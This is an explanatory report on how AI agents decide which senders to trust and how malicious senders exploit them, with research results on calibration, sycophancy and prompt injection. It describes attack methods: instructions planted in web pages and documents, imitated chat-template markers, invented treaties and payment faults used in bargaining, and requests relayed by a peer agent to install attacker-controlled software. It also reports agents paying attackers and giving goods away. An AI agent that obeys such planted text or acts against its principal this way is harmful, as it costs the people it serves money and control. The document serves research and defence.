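# How AI agents decide which senders to trust, and how malicious senders exploit them

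## Agents, senders and calibrated trust

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, browsing the web, buying goods or sending messages. Much of what it reads comes from parties other than the one it works for, including sellers, advisers, strangers and other agents. Some of these parties are wrong, and some want to harm or use the people the agent works for, so the agent has to decide how far to rely on each message. Philosophers, psychologists and economists studied the same problem in people long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

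Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy replacement pumps, which its regular supplier sells for $50,000. On an online marketplace, the agent receives a message from another company's agent, with which it has never dealt. The sender claims that a supplier the manufacturer has never used sells the same pumps for $40,000. It recommends switching and asks the purchasing agent to pay today, in advance, into an account whose number it provides. If the offer is genuine, the manufacturer saves $10,000. If the supplier never ships, the manufacturer loses the $40,000 and still has to buy the pumps for $50,000.

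The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists Claude's principals as itself, the operators who build products on its models and the end users. A sender is any person, program or other agent that produced a message the agent reads. The marketplace is a multi-agent system, in which agents exchange messages while working together, trading or competing. The sender of the tip is a peer, meaning another agent in the same system with no authority over the agent that receives the message.

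*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with extra modules such as memory and tools, and points out that each addition gives attackers another way in. One of the attacks it catalogues is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent obeys them instead of its principal. For example, a product page might include a line telling visiting agents to pay a certain account.

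### Claims, advice and requests

The tip about the pumps contains a claim, a piece of advice and a request. The claim is that the supplier sells these pumps for $40,000, and the agent can look for evidence that this is true or false. The advice is to buy there. Advice can rest on true claims and still be bad for the principal, for instance if the pumps are genuine and cheap but arrive a month late, so the agent has to ask whether following it would serve the manufacturer. The request is to pay into the account today. A request is neither true nor false, so the agent has to ask whether the sender has standing to make it and what would happen if the agent complied.

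*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, connects assertions and requests to different kinds of authority. People who assert something typically claim to know it and expect to be believed for that reason, while people who request something typically claim practical or moral authority and expect compliance. A peer may well know more than the purchasing agent about the price of pumps, but it has no authority over the manufacturer's money. A purchasing agent that mistakes knowledge for authority may pay an invoice just because the sender quotes prices correctly.

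Prompt injection, in these terms, occurs when an agent treats a request from a sender without standing as an order from its principal. A false price is bad advice but contains no instruction, so software that strips instructions out of incoming text would let it through. Defending against injection and defending against bad advice are therefore partly separate problems.

### Mistaken and hostile senders

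Sperber and colleagues write that people who listen to others risk being "accidentally or intentionally misinformed". The sender of the pump tip may have read an outdated price list, or may be part of a fraud in which the new supplier is a front. The manufacturer loses the same $40,000 in both cases, but the agent's remedies differ. A mistaken sender may well correct itself when the agent asks where the price came from, but a malicious sender, one that wants the agent to act against its principal's interests, can have an answer ready.

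Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty a greater danger than incompetence. They argue that other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we do not, so relying on their competence would benefit us even if we did it blindly. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and a speaker who wants to produce a certain effect does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. The argument about competence applies poorly to AI agents because it assumes that speakers and listeners are similarly competent, whereas a small model may be advising a far more capable one, or the reverse.

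Many senders fall somewhere between honest error and fraud. A peer that earns a commission on each sale may have no intent to harm the manufacturer, but it gains from the sale whether or not the pumps are good. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, asked 77 adults to rate a credit card that someone had recommended to them, then to rate it again supposing that the recommender would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants gave the recommendation less weight as the bonus grew. When the recommender was a stranger, ratings could fall below neutral, which meant participants took praise for the card as a sign that it might be bad for them. The bonus changed the recommender's motive but not their knowledge, and formal models of motive also treat competence and motive as separate grounds for doubt.

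### Vigilance towards source and content

Vigilance means judging a message by its content and by its sender's competence and motives before relying on it. Sperber and colleagues contrast it with blind trust but hold that it is compatible with ordinary trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move among strangers without hesitation because everyone monitors where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention to anyone who looks absent-minded or aggressive. The account also depends on separating comprehension from acceptance, since a listener can understand what a speaker wants her to believe or do and still decline.

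One half of vigilance concerns who is speaking. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she has the information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whose word on Japanese prints is usually reliable but deserves more doubt if she owns the print and wants to sell it. Judging trust in this much detail takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those that others gave without a time limit. An agent could similarly rely on a professional tone or a familiar company name.

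The other half concerns whether the message is plausible. A valid proof deserves belief whoever presents it, and a contradiction deserves none. Most messages fall in between, and the listener tests them against what she already believes, mainly against the beliefs that came to mind while she was working out what the message meant. If the two conflict, she has a choice to make:

- When she considers the source unreliable, she can drop the message.
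- When the source is authoritative and her own belief is weak, she can correct the belief.
- When she is confident of both, she has to lower her confidence in one of them, and it may take conscious thought to decide which.

A price 20 percent below the regular one fits what the purchasing agent knows about the market, while a price 90 percent below would not. This kind of check is weak because an agent most needs advice on matters it knows little about, where it has the least knowledge to test the advice against.

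Researchers disagree about whether people are vigilant by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if people accept a statement first and correct it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to the participants if a statement such as "A Monishna is a star" was false. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as that a certain man is a good father, and found no automatic acceptance. This supports the view that people check when they have some reason to care, though it doesn't show how hard they check.

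Sperber and colleagues think that vigilance evolved together with human communication, since people who believed everything would have stopped benefiting from listening. Language models have no such history, so their vigilance, or lack of it, has to come from training, and only experiments on the models can measure it.

### Calibrated trust and its two errors

An agent's trust in a sender is the probability it assigns to a message from that sender being accurate and well meant. Trust is calibrated when this probability matches how often the sender's messages meet that description. If eight in ten of a peer's tips do, calibrated trust in the next one is 0.8, unless something sets that tip apart. The match has to hold for each sender separately. On a marketplace where seven in ten messages are accurate and well meant, an agent that assigns 0.7 to every sender is right on average but cannot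 tell a good adviser from a fraud.

Credulity is giving a sender more trust than the evidence supports, and the opposite error is excessive suspicion. Automation research has long distinguished two similar errors, excessive reliance and disuse. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) takes that distinction as the starting point for its tests of language models. Credulity costs the manufacturer $40,000, a loss that someone will notice. The manufacturer also loses $10,000 whenever suspicion leads the agent to turn down a good tip, but that loss doesn't appear in the accounts.

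Language models make both errors, and correcting one can cause the other. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity. They measured how far each model's own estimate moved from the average of the other sources (scored 0) towards the figure of one dissenting source (scored 1). In some versions, the dissenter backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. The models were credulous. When added to a plausible description of method, these statistics gave the dissenter about 74 percent of the extra influence that valid statistics did.

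Pradhan and Goley then added a checklist to the instructions that named the exact statistical faults to look for. With the checklist, the weight Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the impossible statistics fell from 0.64 to 0.19, but the weight it gave the valid ones also fell, from 0.72 to 0.42. The results across models are more mixed than the blanket scepticism Pradhan and Goley describe. GPT-5.4 went from 0.48 to 0.26 on the impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 on the valid ones, so it seems to have distinguished between them fairly well. Two of the smaller models gave the impossible statistics more weight with the checklist than without it. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had little effect on any of the six models.

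### When to follow advice

Even a perfectly calibrated agent needs a rule for turning trust into action, because what it should do depends on the stakes. Write *t* for its trust in the sender, *G* for the gain if the advice is good and *L* for the loss if the advice is bad, and count ignoring the advice as zero. Following it then yields, on average, *tG* − (1 − *t*)*L*. The agent should follow when this is positive:

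*tG* > (1 − *t*)*L*

*tG* + *tL* > *L*

*t* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For the pumps, in thousands of dollars, *G* is 10 and *L* is 40. The threshold is 40/50, or 0.8.

The rule goes back to the sociologist James Coleman. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, he argues that placing trust is placing a bet, and that a rational actor makes it when the odds that the other party is trustworthy exceed *L*/*G*, the possible loss divided by the possible gain. If the loss is four times the gain, the probability of trustworthiness must exceed 0.8. One of his cases is a London banker who, after a telephone call, committed £200,000 to free a Norwegian client's ship from an Amsterdam yard, without a contract or any other paperwork. The banker knew exactly how much he could lose, but the gain, future business from the shipowner, was harder to value. Had he valued it at £5,000, he would have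 needed to be almost 98 percent sure that the shipowner was trustworthy.

Because the threshold depends on the stakes, an agent can be justified in relying on a sender for one decision but not for another. Suppose the purchasing agent's trust in its unknown peer is 0.6 and the new supplier offers different terms.

| Decision | *G* ($ thousand) | *L* ($ thousand) | Threshold | At trust 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
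| Pay for the whole order in advance | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | Decline |
| Pay in advance for a tenth of the order | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | Decline |
| Pay after delivery and inspection, at the risk of a delay that costs $2,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | Accept |

Paying only after inspection lowers the threshold, because the loss from a bad tip is then small compared with the gain from a good one. Shrinking the order does not lower it, since the gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion, though a trial order may still be worth placing for what it reveals about the supplier.

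The rule makes three simplifications. It treats all advice as either good or bad. It assumes indifference to risk, so a firm that could not survive a $40,000 loss should require more than 0.8. It also assumes that ignoring the advice is worth zero. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) cite a version from Snijders and Keren that drops this last assumption, (*S* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*), where *S* is the sure outcome of not trusting, *G* the good outcome of trusting and *B* the bad one. If the regular supplier offers $5,000 off for today only, *S* rises from 0 to 5, and the threshold for the tip rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

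An agent can often check a tip before deciding whether to follow it. At a trust of 0.95, the tip clears the threshold easily, but following it unchecked still carries an expected loss of 0.05 × $40,000, or $2,000, so a check certain to expose a bad tip is worth up to that amount. Chu and Huang stress that a reliable partner may need checking when errors are costly, and that checking an unreliable one is pointless if the result cannot change the decision. Many current models check too often. In 32 of Chu and Huang's simulated collaborations, the cheapest course was to skip an optional test of a partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models, made the optimal choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios. However, the prompts specified how each partner behaved and what each action cost, and a purchasing agent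 on a real marketplace does not have that information.

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's model takes the probability *t* as given, without explaining how the trusting party arrives at it or what would change it. In his own model, the trusting party estimates how strongly the other is tempted to exploit the trust, given its incentives and character. A fixed probability may be adequate for a mistaken sender, because an outdated price list does not become more wrong when the order is large. But a hostile sender chooses when to deceive, so its advice can be sound on every small order and false on the one where *L* is greatest.

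## How instruction-following training makes agents credulous

Before a purchasing agent can apply the threshold rule to a tip about pumps, it has to estimate how much to trust the sender. Instruction-following training gives a language model little practice at this, because in a typical training example someone gives an instruction and a good response carries it out. One explanation for agents' credulity is that models learn from such examples to follow any instruction they read, even if the sender has no authority to give it.

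### From training examples to a habit

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast amount of text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents. If a user types a question, a base model may well add more questions, because questions often come in lists. Instruction-following training then rewards the model for carrying out the requests in a prompt.

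This training usually begins with supervised examples. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which each example contains an instruction, sometimes input data, and a response. The instruction might be to provide a recipe for a given dish, and the data the single word "Omelette". Training makes the model more likely to respond with an omelette recipe. Many instructions come with no data. AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general instructions that the paper uses for testing, includes data for only 208 of them. For the rest, the whole prompt comes from the person the response should serve.

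Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices and adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation does without the reward model and minimises a loss over the pairs:

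loss = −log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*₂ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the preferred response and *y*₂ the rejected one. *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model now gives to a response, and *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gave before this stage. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to their starting probabilities.

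The formula treats the prompt as a single block, with no term for who wrote which part, so a model learns to treat senders differently only if the preferred responses differ with the sender. Chen and colleagues used this same loss to defend against prompt injection, training on pairs in which the preferred response ignores an instruction planted in the data.

In ordinary training examples, the writer of the instruction is nearly always the party the model should serve, so a model can score well without distinguishing the two. Chen and colleagues had to construct counterexamples by taking the instruction from one example and pasting it into the data of another. In one, a request for a recipe comes with the data "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?", and the right response is still a recipe.

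Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but usually ones that would be harmful no matter who sent them. Paying an invoice for pumps is an ordinary office task, and the agent can't tell from the wording of the request whether the sender has any right to the money.

When the model runs as an agent, it reads everything as one sequence of tokens. Software called a chat template joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages or messages, adding markers that show where each part begins and what role it has. Good software stops outside text from producing a genuine marker, but an attacker can still imitate one, or write a fake answer to the user's request followed by a fake new request.

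A model that receives instructions and data as a single sequence may still keep track of which text is an instruction. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, looked for this distinction in the internal states of two instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They presented the same command, such as one to calculate 24 plus 76, either as a task for the model or as part of a note to be summarised. A simple classifier reading the internal states could tell the two apart, scoring about 0.92 on both models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could do so even when the test prompts reversed the link between role and quotation marks in its training prompts. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51. The test was easy because the user's wording made the command's role fairly plain, but the result suggests that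 a model can register that a command is only data, and that the problem is in how it then acts.

According to the training account, the model has learned to treat a request as a reason to act, but this is an inference. The training stages, the format of the examples and the merging of all text into one sequence are documented. The claim that instructions in the training data nearly always come from the party the model should serve is based on what the datasets look like, and a count of the exceptions would give it stronger support.

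Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, found that an attack can work better when it appears to come from somewhere other than the user. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct school mathematics problems, then showed it a malicious text, and counted an attack as successful when a correct answer turned into a wrong one. Texts that told the model to disregard its earlier reasoning succeeded about 70 percent of the time as a casual follow-up in the conversation, and about 92 to 96 percent of the time when they looked like a message from another agent, the output of a tool or a retrieved document. A habit of serving whoever speaks in the user's place would not by itself explain this difference.

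Mishra and colleagues suggest that such formats may seem authoritative. Another possible reason is that the supervised examples include input data meant to be used, and a model would gain nothing by treating the word "Omelette" as unreliable. Training may therefore teach models to rely on supplied material as well as to obey users. Nobody has shown that this causes the difference, but if it does, the habit would be broader than deference to the user, and more dangerous for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

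### Are better instruction followers easier to exploit?

If credulity is a by-product of learning to follow instructions, models that follow instructions better should be easier to exploit. Chen and colleagues tested this on three of Meta's Llama models without added defences. From least to most skilled at following instructions, these were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Attacks succeeded most often against Llama-3.3-70B on every benchmark in the comparison.

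Chen and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models of different sizes on identical data, so they assumed that Meta had trained the three models in similar ways. That assumption looks doubtful for the two 70B models, which are the same size but differ in skill, so their training probably differed too. The difference may have been better instruction-following training, which would fit the account, but the details of how Meta trained the later model are unknown.

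Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) provide the other main support in *Self-Study Reconsidered*. They studied systems in which a language model writes and answers questions about a document to produce training material for another model. They placed a short instruction in the middle of each passage and measured how often the answer followed it. For one instruction that conflicted with a request to summarise the passage, compliance in Alibaba's Qwen3 family rose from 26 percent at 1.7B parameters to 74 percent at 4B and 95 percent at 32B.

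Alimaskina and colleagues attribute the smallest model's good behaviour mainly to its inability to carry out the competing instruction. This complicates any comparison between strong and weak models, because an attack fails whether the model declines to obey or tries to obey and does it badly. In the same experiments, all six models, including the 1.7B one, complied close to 100 percent of the time with embedded instructions to refuse the task. Compliance rose with model size only when the instruction contradicted the task. When the instruction was to answer in JSON, a structured data format, compliance ranged from 31 to 98 percent across the models with no steady relation to size.

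Chen and colleagues' results for two undefended Qwen models show the same thing. When the injected text only told the model to print a certain word, the attack succeeded every time on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.6-27B. The models differed on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to complete 97 tasks and an attack succeeds if the agent calls a tool the attacker has chosen. The smaller model completed fewer than half of the tasks even without an attack, so it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions too.

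| Model | Defences | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 43.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | None added | 56.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None added | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 89.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Developer's own | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | Developer's own | 79.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | Developer's own | 80.4% | 0.2% |
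| Gemini 3 Pro | Developer's own | 92.8% | 2.3% |

Among the four undefended models, attack success rises with skill at ordinary tasks but not with size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and was exploited far less often than Qwen3.6-27B. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between models. Dividing attack success by the share of ordinary tasks completed gives 0.30 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.08 for Qwen3-4B, nearly a fourfold difference. This correction is crude, because the attacker's tasks may be easier or harder than the user's and the two models come from different generations, but it leaves open the possibility that the more skilled agent is also more obliging.

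The commercial models do not fit this pattern. GPT-5 completed about as many tasks as GPT-4o, and the attack almost never worked on it. Chen and colleagues warn that these products may include hidden filters outside the model, so they are a poor test of what training does to the model itself. The results still show that a very capable agent can resist this kind of attack. However, the protection was inconsistent. On a test that hides simple, unrelated instructions in a text and counts a success if any of six versions of the attack works, attackers succeeded against GPT-5 in 52.6 percent of cases and against GPT-4o in 37.4 percent.

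Search ranking shows the effect of model size more clearly, because researchers can measure how well each model ranks documents before anyone attacks it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, had models choose the more relevant of two documents, then inserted text into the rejected document and asked again. One attack directly told the model to choose that document, and the other redefined what counts as relevant. The ranking quality scores in the table come from a separate test, on a scale from 0 to 1, in which ordinary keyword search scored 0.51.

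| Model | Ranking quality without attack | Success of direct order | Success of new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
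| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 0.66 | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 4.4% | 3.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and Google's Gemma models mostly fit that pattern. But the smallest Gemma ranks documents much worse than keyword search does, so its resistance is weak evidence. In the Qwen family, the direct order worked on nearly every model, and most often on the smallest. The redefined criteria barely moved the 8B model but almost always moved the 32B one, a difference that is harder to dismiss because the two rank documents equally well. However, the redefined criteria also moved the 0.6B model three times in four, so vulnerability did not consistently increase with size.

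The Flan-T5 models are the hardest for the training account to explain. They were also instruction-tuned and rank documents competently, yet the attacks almost never worked on them. Unlike the other models in the table, which process text from left to right, Flan-T5 has a separate encoder that reads the whole input in both directions before the model starts to write. Yin and colleagues think this design, together with pretraining on filling gaps in text, probably explains the difference, though they did not test either cause separately. Flan-T5 may also resist unfamiliar instructions partly because it is bad at following them, which would fit the training account better. When Yin and colleagues asked it to put several documents in order, it could not produce the required list even without an attack.

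Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studied a different kind of exposure, in which planted preferences, instructions or false facts reach an agent through its prompts and tools. Across 20 models, the planted material appeared in 20 to 100 percent of responses. In a matched comparison of seven models, size accounted for a quarter of the variation, which was not statistically significant (*R*² = 0.25, *p* = 0.256), though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The type of task made a much clearer difference. The same method of planting material succeeded 98.9 percent of the time in security analysis and 27.8 percent of the time in code recommendation.

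The prediction therefore holds in a weaker form than the account suggests. More capable models can carry out more of what an attacker asks, and they often do when no one has trained or protected them against it. It matters little to the manufacturer whose money is at stake whether a weaker agent would have refused the fraudulent payment or bungled it, but it matters a good deal to the causal question, because greater competence is not evidence that a model has become more trusting.

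### Sycophancy and false claims

All of these experiments, except some of Wang's, are about requests. Training could also make a model too ready to believe what people tell it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans distinguish this from agreement on matters of taste, which may be what the user wants.

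Preference training can make models sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues, cited by De Marez and colleagues, found that agreement with a user's stated views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred in a dataset for this kind of training. They also found that optimising responses against a model of those preferences could increase several forms of sycophancy. If raters like being agreed with, even slightly, the training loss rewards agreement whether or not they intend it to.

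One would then expect instruction-tuned models to yield more often than base models. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 openly available models from six families, ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question came with the right answer and a plausible wrong one. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it preferred the right answer with nothing added and could also produce that answer unprompted at least once in 20 tries. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong answer and recorded whether the model switched.

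They describe a switch as a contest between two quantities. The model's preference for the truth is

*S* = log *P*(right answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

and the added sentence pushes *S* down. The model switches if the push is larger than the value *S* had beforehand. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so that *S* is log 9, or about 2.2. A push of 2.5 takes it to −0.3, and the model now favours the wrong answer. A model that began at 0.99 has an *S* of about 4.6. The same push leaves it at 2.1, and it still gives the right answer a probability of 0.89. Two models can thus be equally easy to push and still differ in how often they switch.

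De Marez and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of 23 models under the form of pressure that harmed each model most. The instruction-tuned version was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. The advantage was statistically reliable above 7 billion parameters, but there was no reliable difference below that size. Among the smaller models, tuning raised the worst-case switching rate by a median of 0.42 where it did harm, and lowered it by a median of only 0.09 where it helped.

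On identical questions, the base models switched answers under pressure 23.3 percent of the time and the tuned models 16.3 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the tuned models' stronger initial preference for the truth. Once De Marez and colleagues allowed for the wider spread of the tuned models' preferences, they could not detect any difference in how far pressure moved the two groups. The tuned models were no better at discounting a bad source, but pressure generally had to move them further before they switched.

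This protection works only where the model knows the answer. De Marez and colleagues left out questions that a model got wrong on its own, because they wanted to study the loss of knowledge it already had. A purchasing agent that has never heard of a supplier has no firm view about whether that supplier delivers. Its *S* is close to zero, and even a weak push could decide its answer. The robustness in 17 of 23 pairs is therefore little evidence of how agents handle advice on subjects they know nothing about.

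The pressure also worked when it came from people other than the user. Averaged over all models, a claim from an expert made the model switch its answer 55 percent of the time, and a testimonial from a random person did so 46 percent of the time. The user's own opinion caused a switch 17 percent of the time when the user sounded very unsure and 47 percent when very sure, so a confident user had about as much influence as a random stranger. The rate was 21 percent for an appeal to majority opinion and 33 percent for an offer of money for the wrong answer. Stating that the user was a professor or a child, without suggesting an answer, caused a switch less than 1 percent of the time. All of these statements were inside the user's prompt, so the experiment can't show how a model would treat a stranger who wrote to it directly. But it isn't obvious that rewarding a model for pleasing the user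 would teach it to believe a random third party.

Much of the apparent conflict with the injection studies comes from differences in what the experiments measured. De Marez and colleagues tested claims, and a model that knows the truth can use it to reject a false claim. Being more confident in the facts doesn't protect a model in the same way against a request to send money. They also compared models that had instruction-following training with models that had not, whereas Chen, Alimaskina, Yin and their colleagues compared only models that had it, and asked whether the larger or more skilful ones were easier to attack. A company could therefore find both that instruction tuning makes its agent harder to persuade that a known price is wrong, and that a more capable tuned agent is easier to trick into paying an invoice.

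### How far training is the cause

The evidence is against instruction tuning as the origin of credulity about false claims. Base models already yielded to such claims in almost a quarter of cases, and instruction tuning reduced the problem in most of the larger models. Preference training may still contribute to it, because the tuned models had been through every stage of training that follows pretraining. One stage could have made them more sycophantic while another more than offset this by increasing their confidence in the truth. OLMo2's developers have released versions of the model from each stage, which would allow the stages to be compared, but De Marez and colleagues did not analyse those versions separately.

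Instruction-following training makes agents easier to exploit through requests, because a base model that merely continues text does not reliably carry out anyone's instructions. The account also depends on a stronger claim, that models obey the wrong senders because their training examples never taught them to tell senders apart. Defensive training with examples that do teach this has succeeded, which is some evidence for the claim. Mishra and colleagues provide more. They tested six versions of a model from a training run against malicious follow-up messages. Attacks in that form succeeded only 18 percent of the time, but the same attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time when they arrived as retrieved documents. Models seem to learn to resist attacks largely in the form they saw in training, so they may put up very little resistance to a sender who never appears in the examples.

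The fact that a remedy works does not show that its absence caused the problem. A better test would start from one base model and train several copies on the same tasks, varying only how many examples contain an instruction from someone the model should not obey. The attacks would have to be simple enough for every copy to carry out, so that inability would not be mistaken for resistance. None of these studies ran that experiment with ordinary instruction-following training. If the copies trained without such examples obeyed strangers most often, the missing examples would be a cause. If all the copies obeyed equally, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps pretraining or the left-to-right design that Flan-T5 lacks.

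## What malicious senders do and how often it works

A malicious sender does not need to know why agents are credulous. It can try one message after another until something works, and researchers have done much the same in simulated markets, offices and software projects. The tactics they tested differ in what they exploit:

- False credentials and social proof exploit an agent's reliance on reputation.
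- Borrowed authority exploits its readiness to defer to its principal, the law or an official document.
- Requests from a peer exploit the confidence that agents place in colleagues.
- Help offered at a price exploits the agent's need to finish its task.
- Group pressure exploits its tendency to do what others around it are doing.

A single attack can combine several of these techniques. Success rates are hard to compare across studies because some researchers report the share of attempts that succeed, while others count a model as vulnerable if any one of several attempts succeeds.

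### False credentials and social proof

A purchasing agent that cannot inspect a supplier's pumps has to judge the supplier by signs such as industry awards and customer reviews. Reviews work through social proof, the tendency to take other people's choices as evidence of quality. A dishonest supplier can invent awards and reviews at almost no cost.

Microsoft's researchers tested how agents respond to manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with outdoor seating and empanadas, ask several businesses about their menus and make a reservation. Some businesses tried to win customers with fake reviews, fake awards or prompt injection. Some leading models resisted all of these tactics, while other models sent every payment to the attackers.

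The models that did badly were mostly small or old. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft study, reports that GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b were vulnerable to prompt injection in this market and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The study also mentions only prompt injection here. An injected instruction is an order to pay, whereas a fake award is only a reason to pay, so the total loss of payments is weak evidence that a fake award alone would deceive an agent.

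A malicious business in this market might not have needed a credential, because between 80 and 100 percent of the agents accepted the first proposal they received. The researchers estimated that answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality. When they increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, almost every model made worse purchases, measured by what the goods were worth to the customer minus the price, because the agents still contacted only a few businesses. An agent that takes the first offer has nothing to compare it with, so it loses one of the main ways to check a message's content. In the pump market, a fraudulent supplier could profit from this just by replying before the honest ones.

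### Borrowed authority

Some senders falsely claim the backing of a person or rule that the agent has reason to respect. Prompt injection is the clearest example, since the planted text is written to look like an order from the principal. Other senders cite a law, a technical limit or an official document. Huang and colleagues mention *Wall Street Journal* journalists who manipulated an AI agent running a vending machine. The journalists showed it fabricated official documents, among other tricks, and it gave away snacks and accepted deals at a loss.

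Huang and colleagues then tested invented constraints of this kind in a bargaining game. A seller has ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. A buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. The agents have five turns to agree on a deal or walk away. When GPT-5.1 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special tactics, every round ended within the range that benefits both.

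The researchers then had a language model invent unfamiliar tactics for the buyer. They gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as climate science and ancient trade routes, and asked for about 12 tactics from each, or about 30,000 in all. The buyers' excuses for a low price included a non-existent treaty, an emergency that would make the beans worthless and a fault in their own payment software. Faced with these tactics, GPT-5.1 sometimes sold beans for less than the $4 each was worth to it. Huang and colleagues say that forthcoming work finds a similar pattern in GPT-5.4.

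Believing the buyer only partly explains these losses. A seller that accepted $2 because the buyer said the beans would soon be worthless was too credulous, since selling would have made sense if that were true. But a seller told that the buyer's software could not pay more than $2 should have kept the beans even if it believed the claim. By selling, it treated the buyer's problem as its own and failed to ask whether the sale served its principal.

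Huang and colleagues suspect that training protects models mainly against tricks that work on people. People write the text that models learn from, judge their responses and design the attacks used to test them, so tricks that few people would fall for rarely appear at any stage. This fits their observation that aggressive demands and emotional appeals often failed where stranger arguments for the same low price succeeded, but they did not test the explanation by changing a model's training. The experiment is better evidence that such losses happen than of how common they are, though an attacker who can generate 30,000 tactics needs only a few to work.

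### The standing of a peer

An agent may refuse a request from a user or a document but carry out the same request from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this on 18 models available in July 2025. They gave each model command-line access to a computer and tried to make it install software that would give an attacker control of the computer.

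The request arrived by three routes. In the first, a user made it directly. In the second, an innocent user asked an ordinary question and the agent retrieved a document in which the attacker had hidden the request. In the third, a different agent retrieved the document and passed the request on to the agent that had command-line access.

| Route | Models that ran the software | Share |
|---|---|---|
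| Direct request from a user | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

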